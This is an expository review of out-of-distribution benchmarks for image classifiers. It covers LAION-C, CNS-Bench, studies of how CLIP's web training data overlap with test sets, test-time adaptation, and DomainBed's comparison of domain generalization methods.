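Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web data. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions. The test has also lost some of its value because, as they recount, some augmentation methods raised ImageNet-C scores only by resembling its corruptions.

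The search shows that such images exist in the training data, but not how common they are. For a broader comparison, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of the features a network extracts from two sets of images. The FID to LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C. They also point out that models score lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that its images are less familiar, because a test can be harder for other reasons.

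Familiar corruptions can still cause errors. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% and fell little with severity. But in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP without any adaptation averaged only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. *SwordBench* (2026) also found that Gaussian noise noticeably lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. (*SwordBench* leaves out severity 5, where the corruption often hides the object.) The results aren't directly comparable, partly because many of the models that Li and colleagues tested were trained further on ImageNet after training on web data. But they suggest that a few noisy pictures among millions in the training data don't make a model robust to noise. A low score on ImageNet-C therefore still reveals a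 weakness, though a high score is no longer good evidence of generalization.

### The six distortions of LAION-C

Li and colleagues looked for distortions artificial enough to be rare even among billions of web images. They chose six, each at five levels of intensity.

| Distortion | Change to the picture | From weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photographs of matching average colour replace the original tiles | Larger tiles at each level |
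| Glitched | Random regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Short coloured strokes replace the original detail | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
| Geometric Shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover the picture | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Small patches of other photographs cover the picture | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Squares in a 14 × 14 grid become lighter or darker in alternation | Small to extreme changes in brightness |

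The distortions also test different abilities. Mosaic and Stickers add fragments of unrelated objects, so a model has to judge the picture as a whole. Glitched and Vertical Lines destroy texture, which many networks rely on.

The distortions in LAION-C may be new to models trained on web images, but this isn't certain. Li and colleagues based the program for Glitched on a public tool, so the web probably contains some images like those it makes. They also chose the distortions partly by difficulty. In early tests, models classified images with simpler distortions accurately, and the researchers then set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer scored no better than chance. The low scores partly reflect these choices. Selection by difficulty also affects scores on ImageNet-A, whose creators chose individual images rather than only types and strengths of distortion.

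The benchmark has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, with 273 ImageNet validation images in each. Each image appears with six distortions at five levels, for a total of 131,040 pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, including older networks trained only on ImageNet and large transformers trained on web data. They converted predictions over ImageNet's 1,000 classes into one of the 16 by averaging the probabilities of the ImageNet classes that belong to each broad class. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a sample of 48,000 pictures.

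To test whether the distortions destroy the information needed to classify the images, the researchers trained a large vision transformer further on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images must still contain usable information, though not necessarily the information people use.

LAION-C separates models more clearly than older tests do. Among nine models pretrained on LAION data, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common benchmarks. The order of the models changed less. For 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement, was 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C. If there are no ties, the two benchmarks rank 83% of model pairs in the same order.

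### The comparison with people

Nineteen students took part in the laboratory experiment. Each sat in a dark cabin with a chin rest, 65 cm from the screen. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy. They first practiced on distortions that were not in the test. Each student then judged 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 answers.

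The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensity levels. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time. EVA-G and EVA02-L, two large vision transformers, had the highest overall scores.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
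| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. The strongest models' averages support this, but a ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%. The 55.2% for the "best person" is an average of the best human score on each of the six distortions, not one individual's score. Each student apparently saw only two distortions, so about six people saw each one, and a larger group might well have included someone better.

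The models' lead over people comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, EVA02-L averages 63.3% and the best people 64.0%. Shapes and stickers cover between 62% and 93% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that models classify such pictures partly from the visible background, a shortcut like recognizing a cow by its pasture. Masked image modelling, which trains a model to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture, may also contribute to the lead. EVA models were trained this way, so covered objects may be more familiar to them than the rarity of such pictures on the web suggests.

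The students and the models were also tested under different conditions. The students had only a few seconds per picture, and the models had learned from ImageNet photographs like those distorted for the test. But each student apparently saw 300 pictures with the same distortion and could get used to it, while the models were not updated during the test.

To see whether people and models fail on the same pictures, the researchers computed error consistency:

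κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two observers who are each right half the time would agree on 50% of the pictures by chance. If they agree on 65%, κ is 0.3. Between people and models, κ was at most about 0.45, so similar accuracy doesn't mean that models recognize objects the way people do.

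### Continuous shifts in CNS-Bench

LAION-C gives up realism for novelty, since no camera produces a mosaic of other photographs. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) instead generates shifts that occur in the world, which avoids relying on synthetic corruptions, a poor guide to most natural shifts in the 204-model study. It has eight changes of style (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six kinds of bad weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm).

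The pictures come from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image that fits a text remains. One could simply ask it for "a fox" and then for "a fox in heavy snow", but the second picture might show another fox in another pose, and there would be nothing in between. Dünkel and colleagues instead trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, for every combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. If θ stands for the model's original weights and θ_LoRA for the adapter's, the picture comes from a model with weights

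θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

The number s sets the strength of the shift. At s = 0 there is none, and higher values add more snow or more of a painting's style. The benchmark uses six values, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The adapter is active only for the last 75% of the denoising steps. By then the picture's layout is largely settled, so the fox stays roughly where it was.

A higher setting doesn't always give a visibly stronger effect. In a small study, people clearly recognized the intended shift in 24% of pictures at setting 1.0 and in 84% at 2.5. Measured with CLIP, the effect increased in 73% of the steps from one setting to the next.

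### Filters and failure points

A strong adapter can change the fox so much that it is no longer a fox, and the benchmark would then count a classifier's correct answer as wrong. Dünkel and colleagues use four automatic checks to find such pictures. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with a text, which names only the class in one check and both the class and the shift in the other. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They remove any picture that fails at least two checks.

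On a labelled set of snow and cartoon pictures, this filter removed 88% of the faulty images and 12% of the good ones. An earlier method that relied on CLIP's text comparison alone removed 90% of the faulty images but also 36% of the good ones. Many of the good images it discarded were hard to classify, so using it made classifiers look more robust than they were. The researchers also kept a scene only if all six versions of it passed, which left 192,168 of 420,000 pictures. People checked 300 of these and found three that didn't show the right class.

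The slider lets researchers measure a classifier's failure point, the lowest setting at which it gets a picture wrong. If a model recognizes a fox at 0, 0.5 and 1.0 but not at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5, even if the model is right again at 2.0. The number of failures grows gradually with snow, whereas many of the failures with the cartoon style occur at around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models may start to classify the cartoon images as "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, the model has identified the style correctly, and part of the measured failure comes from the choice of labels.

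Model rankings do change with severity, though not for every shift. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer loses less accuracy than its rivals at weak settings and more at strong ones, while the order under the cartoon style stays the same. The researchers treat two models as tied only if their one-standard-error intervals overlap. This is a lenient test, so some of the smaller changes may be chance. Larger changes appear even in the averages over all 14 shifts:

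| Model | Setting 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network | 93% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 87% | 87% | 86% | 81% |
| ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet | 87% | 82% | 77% | 69% |

ConvNeXt-B starts six points ahead of CLIP and ends two points behind. CLIP and the other transformer start even and end 12 points apart. Dünkel and colleagues found similar changes when they applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels, so a single average like the mCE can hide them on that benchmark too.

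### The shift that comes from generation

A program that blurs a photograph changes nothing else in it, but a generated picture of snow may also differ from a real one in ways unrelated to the snow, and a classifier might fail because of those differences. CNS-Bench reduces this problem by measuring each model's drop in accuracy from slider setting 0, where the pictures are also generated. This cancels out any handicap that is the same at all settings, but not the effect of unnatural details that increase with the slider.

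Dünkel and colleagues also used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's own images, to try to bring the unshifted pictures closer to ImageNet. This lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures from 68% to 74%. In the filtered benchmark, ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 91% at setting 0, compared with 80.2% on real ImageNet photographs. The gap may partly reflect the different classes, but the filters have probably also left pictures that are unusually typical of their class.

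To compare generated weather with real weather, the researchers used OOD-CV, a set of photographs that includes snow, fog and rain. They trained a ResNet-50 on its training images and tested it on both kinds of weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% up to setting 1.5 and fell from 2.0 onwards, but it remained higher than on the real photographs, where it was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog (based on only 24 photographs). Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as low image quality and partly hidden objects. The generated weather could also be too easy, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

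Another check suggests that the generated styles are realistic. After further training on a mixture of generated pictures and ordinary ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 improved from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. The generated styles must therefore have something in common with the real paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R, though this result doesn't show that the generated and real images are equally hard to classify.

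Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data can affect the pictures, so a failure isn't always due to the intended shift. The filter may also add bias, because it keeps pictures whose CLIP and DINOv2 features still resemble those of the original. Of the more than 40 classifiers tested, the ten with the lowest relative corruption errors all build on CLIP or DINOv2. The filter's bias may explain their lead, but their training on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet may explain it just as well.

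## CLIP and the overlap between web-scale training data and test sets

CLIP is an image classifier that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images. It lost far less accuracy on the ImageNet variants than earlier models did, and researchers still disagree about why. CLIP may generalize better, or it may have benefited from the sketches, paintings and even copies of test images that web collections of this size contain.

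### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and those of an image and other captions apart, which researchers call contrastive training. To get a classifier, one writes a short text, or prompt, for every class, such as "a photo of a fox". CLIP then chooses the class whose prompt is closest to the image. If f(x) is the embedding of image x and t_y that of the prompt for class y, the probability of class y is, in the notation of Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*,

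p(y | x) = exp(cos(f(x), t_y) / γ) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x), t_k) / γ)

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, and γ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in cosine affect the probabilities. Suppose γ is 0.01 and a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with the fox prompt, 0.27 with the wolf prompt and 0.25 with the cat prompt. CLIP would then give "fox" a probability of about 95%.

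This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled ImageNet images to do it. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues also wrote several prompts per class and averaged their embeddings. Their best model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

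CLIP and standard ImageNet models were equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP was more accurate under shift. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that ImageNet models typically lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses 6. The slides for their talk, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, show CLIP leading standard ImageNet models by 6 points on one shifted test set and by between 35 and 74 points on four others. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, said it closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. No training method in the 204-model study had come close to that on several natural shifts at once.

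### Captions or images

One explanation is language supervision. A caption may mention a picture's material, setting or style, and a model that learns from such details might depend less on shortcuts than one that only sees the label "fox". Another is that web photographs vary more than ImageNet's in viewpoint, lighting and background. The least flattering explanation is that CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on sketches. The size of the training set is a less likely explanation, since size alone didn't affect effective robustness in the 204-model study.

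To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions by finding the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. The text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and the same encoder as an ordinary classifier on the labels. When accuracy on shifted test sets is plotted against accuracy on the ordinary test set, both kinds of model fall on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions, improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

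Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and dropping most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognize two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. Its effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP trained with all the captions. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, while CLIP scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

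The prompts didn't explain CLIP's effective robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments, some wordings increased it, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because a guess is equally inaccurate on both test sets. Contrastive training on ImageNet images also produced little or no effective robustness.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the images matter more than the captions. However, the models tested were weak, with accuracies of about 30 to 50% on ImageNet, and the conclusion assumes that the lines continue up to the accuracy of the full CLIP. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, image-text training produced more robust models on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, but ordinary training produced more robust ones on all 1,000 classes, on 100 dog classes, and when data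 were scarce. The source of the images also matters. *Quality Not Quantity* compares six web collections and finds that none is best across all shifts.

Knowing that the images are responsible doesn't show whether CLIP generalizes. CLIP might learn what a fox looks like in general from varied photographs, or its training set might contain drawings of foxes. Fang and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities, and OpenAI's training set is private. Later researchers therefore retrained CLIP on parts of LAION-400M, the public dataset in which Li and colleagues found images like those in ImageNet-C.

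### Removing the images most like the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how close LAION comes to each test set. They defined the similarity of two images as the cosine of their embeddings from an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. For a test image tᵢ and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

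sᵢ(D) = max over x in D of cos(f(tᵢ), f(x))

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are closer to LAION than to ImageNet's training set. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled LAION images. It classified 35% correctly when the nearest neighbour had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a copy. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the resemblance improved accuracy, because a sketch that many websites reproduce may also be clearer than most.

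The researchers added ImageNet's training images to about 200 million deduplicated LAION images. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the most similar ImageNet training image was. For example, if the ImageNet image most similar to a sketch of a fox had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. Afterwards, the test set was no more similar to the remaining LAION images than to ImageNet. The researchers then trained a CLIP model (ViT-B/32) from scratch on each reduced collection.

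| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

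A model trained only on ImageNet, with an ImageNet accuracy of 68.3%, would be expected to score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.8%, about 30 points more, after the similar images were removed from its training data. The unpruned model beat the expected score by 36 points, so the similar images account for only about 5 of those points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that such images can't be the main reason for CLIP's performance and that the model learns more general features from large and varied data.

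The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because most sketches stayed in the training data. For a test drawing of a fox, the procedure deletes similar drawings of foxes but keeps drawings of bicycles, teapots, and foxes drawn differently enough. A network can still learn from these how lines on white paper correspond to real objects. The researchers acknowledged this limit. They hadn't tried to remove every sketch because they saw no clear way to decide what counts as one, for example whether to include a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug.

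### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain test images or near copies of them, from domain contamination, where they contain other images of the same kind. For example, if the test image is a pencil drawing of a fox, a training set with a thousand pencil drawings of other animals has domain contamination but no sample contamination.

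The researchers sorted images by texture. A "natural" image has fine texture, as a photograph does, and a "rendition" has flat or simplified texture, as most sketches, paintings and graphics do. Mixed or unclear images, such as a photograph with a large cartoon pasted on it, counted as "ambiguous". They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and used 13,000 of them to train domain classifiers, which are networks that recognize a picture's style regardless of its subject. The classifiers only had to be right when they were confident, so the researchers set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were natural, and likewise for renditions. At its threshold, the classifier for natural images missed more than half of them.

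LAION-Natural contains 57 million of LAION's 200 million images, and LAION-Rendition contains 16 million. At least 7.9% of LAION consists of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The 2023 training set that excluded images close to any of the six test sets still contained more than 11 million renditions, at least 6.4% of its images.

The test sets also mixed styles. In ImageNet-R and several parts of DomainNet, a benchmark that shows the same classes as photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, at least 5% of the images were photographs in a set of renditions or renditions in a set of photographs. A model that has never seen a painting can therefore gain accuracy on a set of paintings by classifying the stray photographs correctly. The researchers used their classifiers to remove these images as well, and then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million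 images of different kinds. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, from 39.6% to 17.8%. All three training sets are the same size, so the number of images can't explain the fall. The quality of the selected photographs can't explain it either, since the model did slightly better on other photographs than the model trained on the random sample. The most convincing evidence is in the middle row, where putting 13 million renditions back in restored the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Cleaning the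 test sets also mattered, because the natural-only model had scored 22.0% on the original rendition sets.

The ratio between the natural-only model and the model trained on the random sample was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that it would also hold for larger sets, which is plausible but untested. LAION-Natural probably still contained some renditions. The classifier's precision was 95% on a separate set of labelled LAION images, so a few million of the 57 million images may not be natural. If some of those are drawings, the effect of training without any drawings would be larger than measured.

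The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the experiments removed different sets of images from the training data. The 2023 experiment removed only close matches for the test drawings, so CLIP could still learn from millions of other drawings and kept most of its accuracy. It lost most of its advantage when the 2024 experiment removed nearly all drawings. The percentages aren't comparable, since 44.8% is for ImageNet-Sketch alone and comes from a model trained on more than three times as many images. The 2024 experiment does overturn the claim that CLIP's results on sketches show generalization to a new style.

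However, training on photographs did help CLIP recognize drawings. A model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in its training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The 2023 study left open whether CLIP can combine what it has learned, for example by recognizing a sketch of a dog after training only on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

Domain contamination doesn't explain CLIP's results on photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the natural-only models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. In the 2023 experiment, removing the training images closest to these three test sets changed accuracy by about 1% or less, in relative terms, on most of the tests. So varied training images remain the best-supported explanation for CLIP's results on unusual photographs. But nobody has removed a whole kind of photograph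 from the training data, such as all chairs lying on their side, and for ImageNet-A it isn't clear what that kind would be.

### Fine-tuning after unlearning

Many engineers fine-tune CLIP, training it further on their own labelled images, instead of using it zero-shot. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked how well fine-tuned models cope with styles absent from CLIP's training data. Retraining CLIP without those styles would have cost too much, so they tried to make an existing model forget them. They attached a small classifier, trained it to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, and trained the image encoder to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images so that the model wouldn't forget everything else.

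The forgetting was only partly selective. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but accuracy on its photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch hardly changed. The resulting model is closer to a damaged CLIP than to a CLIP that has never seen a sketch, so it gives weaker evidence than a model trained on LAION-Natural. The researchers then fine-tuned this model on ImageNet.

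| Model after unlearning | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.8% | 41.8% | 30.7% | 18.2% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8% | 58.4% | 34.7% | 15.0% | 52.6% |
| CLIP-DCA | 75.3% | 64.1% | 40.3% | 22.3% | 60.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 21 points on ImageNet, left it unchanged on ImageNet-R and lowered it on ImageNet-A. Son and colleagues propose CLIP-DCA, which gives the image encoder a separate output for style and trains the classification output to be uncorrelated with it. The model learns about style from 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles, including pixel art. CLIP-DCA's gain of almost 8 points on ImageNet-R is considerable, but some of these styles may well occur in ImageNet-R too. In that case the method works partly by reintroducing what the unlearning had removed.

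### Adapting CLIP during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the images it receives in use, without labels. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 such methods for CLIP under the same conditions, with a ViT-B/16 model. One of the best known, TPT, makes many altered copies of a test image, such as random crops, and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the prompt to reduce the entropy of the average prediction,

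H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

which is low when the copies agree on one class. TPS does the same but shifts the class embeddings directly. ZERO leaves the model alone and lets the confident copies vote. DoTA keeps running statistics of the images seen so far for each class, and DeYO adjusts the layers that rescale the network's internal signals.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of V2, A, R and Sketch | ImageNet-C |
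|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 66.7% | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPT | 68.9% | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| TPS | 70.3% | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| DoTA | 70.7% | 62.5% | 25.8% |
| ZERO | 68.9% | 60.9% | 23.0% |
| DeYO | – | 57.9% | 35.0% |

TPS raises accuracy by 5.8 points on the four variants, but also by 3.6 on ordinary ImageNet images, which means much of the gain comes from better classification in general. Its largest gain is on ImageNet-A, from 47.9% to 58.4%. Most of these methods barely help on ImageNet-C, where CLIP is weakest, but DeYO gains more than nine points there. It gains less than one point on the other variants, probably because blur and noise distort the signals that its layers rescale.

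Using more copies of each image helped TPT at least as much as taking more adjustment steps. In one experiment, raising the number of steps per image from one to 20 increased accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. More copies with a single step brought a similar gain. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting TPT after every image and let the changes build up, accuracy dropped below 10% within about 2,000 images, because early mistakes shaped the later adjustments.

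### What "out-of-distribution" can still mean

ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on LAION. Researchers could call a test set out-of-distribution without naming the training data only when nearly everyone trained on ImageNet. For a web-trained model, a score on ImageNet-Sketch mostly measures how well the training data cover sketches. The score is useful to someone who wants to classify drawings, wherever the ability comes from, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform on images the web lacks, such as those from a new scientific instrument.

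A claim that a model generalizes needs evidence about its training data as well as a test score. If the training data are public, researchers can look for near copies of test images, estimate the share of each style and retrain without a given style, as the LAION studies did. Outsiders can do none of this with a private collection such as OpenAI's. They can still test the model on pictures that are unlikely to be on the web, as LAION-C does, or on data recorded after the training data were collected.

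## DomainBed and the comparison of training methods

Most of CLIP's robustness comes from its training images. Many researchers have instead kept the images fixed and changed the training method, usually for domain generalization, where a model is trained on several domains to do well on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared 13 such methods with ERM under equal conditions and found none that was clearly better. Some later methods beat ERM, but their margin depends on the network, its pretraining and who ran the experiment.

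### PACS and the other datasets

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Each style is a domain. In a leave-one-domain-out test, researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth. They repeat this for each style and average the four results. A network that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained with ERM scored 97.2% on photographs, 84.7% on art, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches, an average of 85.5%.

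Earlier papers used different networks, augmentations and ways of tuning, so a higher score didn't show that the training method was better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote DomainBed, a software package that removes these differences. The original version has 14 methods, including ERM, and seven datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
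| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | 4 styles | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | 4 styles | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera-trap sites | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles | 586,575 | 345 |

On all but the two MNIST datasets, every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and uses the same augmentation. For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. They repeated the whole search three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

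### Invariance, alignment and reweighting

Let Rₑ(f) be the average loss of model f in training domain e. ERM minimizes the sum of these losses, and most domain generalization methods add a term to that sum or weight the losses differently.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one and the same final classifier is the best choice in every training domain. Enforcing this exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each domain at every step, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty:

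minimize over f: Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The number w multiplies the model's output and makes its predictions more or less confident. If the derivative is zero, no change in confidence would lower the loss in that domain. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the pictures of cows and camels come from two countries. The ground identifies the animal correctly in 80% of the pictures from the first country and 90% from the second, while the animal's shape does so in 85% from both. A model that follows either cue with 85% confidence has the same total loss, about 0.85, so ERM doesn't favor either cue. But the model that uses the ground is too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second. The derivatives of its loss are about +0.087 and −0.087. With λ = 100, DomainBed's default, the penalty adds 1.5 to that model's loss and nothing to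 the loss of the model that uses shape.

CORAL, short for "correlation alignment", belongs to a family of methods that make a network's features look alike in all training domains. The version in DomainBed matches their mean and covariance. With μₑ for the mean of the features in domain e and Cₑ for their covariance matrix, one can write its loss as

minimize over f: Σₑ Rₑ(f) + γ · Σ over pairs (e, e′) of ( ‖μₑ − μₑ′‖² + ‖Cₑ − Cₑ′‖² )

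where γ sets the strength of the alignment. This can remove differences in drawing style, but it can also remove useful information. If one camera site has many more deer than another, the average features of its pictures ought to differ. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection to matching feature distributions in general.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss in the worst domain instead of the sum:

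minimize over f: max over e of Rₑ(f)

In practice, Group DRO gives each domain a weight qₑ. At each training step, it multiplies qₑ by exp(η · Rₑ), where Rₑ is the domain's loss and η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and minimizes Σ qₑ · Rₑ. If three domains had constant losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, the weight of the hardest domain would rise from 33% to 53% after 100 steps with η = 0.01.

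Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under certain technical conditions, a solution to this kind of problem is also a solution to ordinary training with suitable weights on the domains. If cows stand on grass in all the training domains, no choice of weights will stop the network from using the grass. The groups in Waterbirds combine class and background, so extra weight on waterbirds on land directly weakens the spurious correlation. DomainBed's groups are whole domains, so reweighting them is less effective at weakening such correlations.

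### Choosing among the trained models

A search over 20 settings yields 20 models, and someone has to choose one without knowing how it will do in a new domain, such as sketches. DomainBed has three rules for model selection.

- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the photographs, art and cartoons and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It relies on the training and test domains being similar.
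- Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the arrival of a new style. For every setting it trains three models, each without one of the three training styles, and tests each on the style left out. The setting with the best average is then used to train a final model on all three styles.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on a sample of the sketches themselves.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the last rule an "oracle" and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, because the task assumes that no labelled sketches are available. They report its results separately and evaluate each hyperparameter setting on the sketches only once, at the end of training.

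The following invented example shows how this rule inflates a score. One method has produced three models.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out training styles | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 76% |
| B | 95% | 80% |
| C | 93% | 83% |

The method scores 76% when training-domain validation selects model A and 83% when test-domain validation selects model C. If a paper compared this 83% with another method's score under training-domain validation, seven points of the difference would come from the selection rule.

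Luck can add to the effect. Suppose 20 models would each classify 80% of all possible sketches correctly, and someone tests them on 400 sketches. Each measured score has a standard error of two points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. DomainBed avoids this part of the inflation by choosing the model on one fifth of the test domain and reporting its accuracy on the rest.

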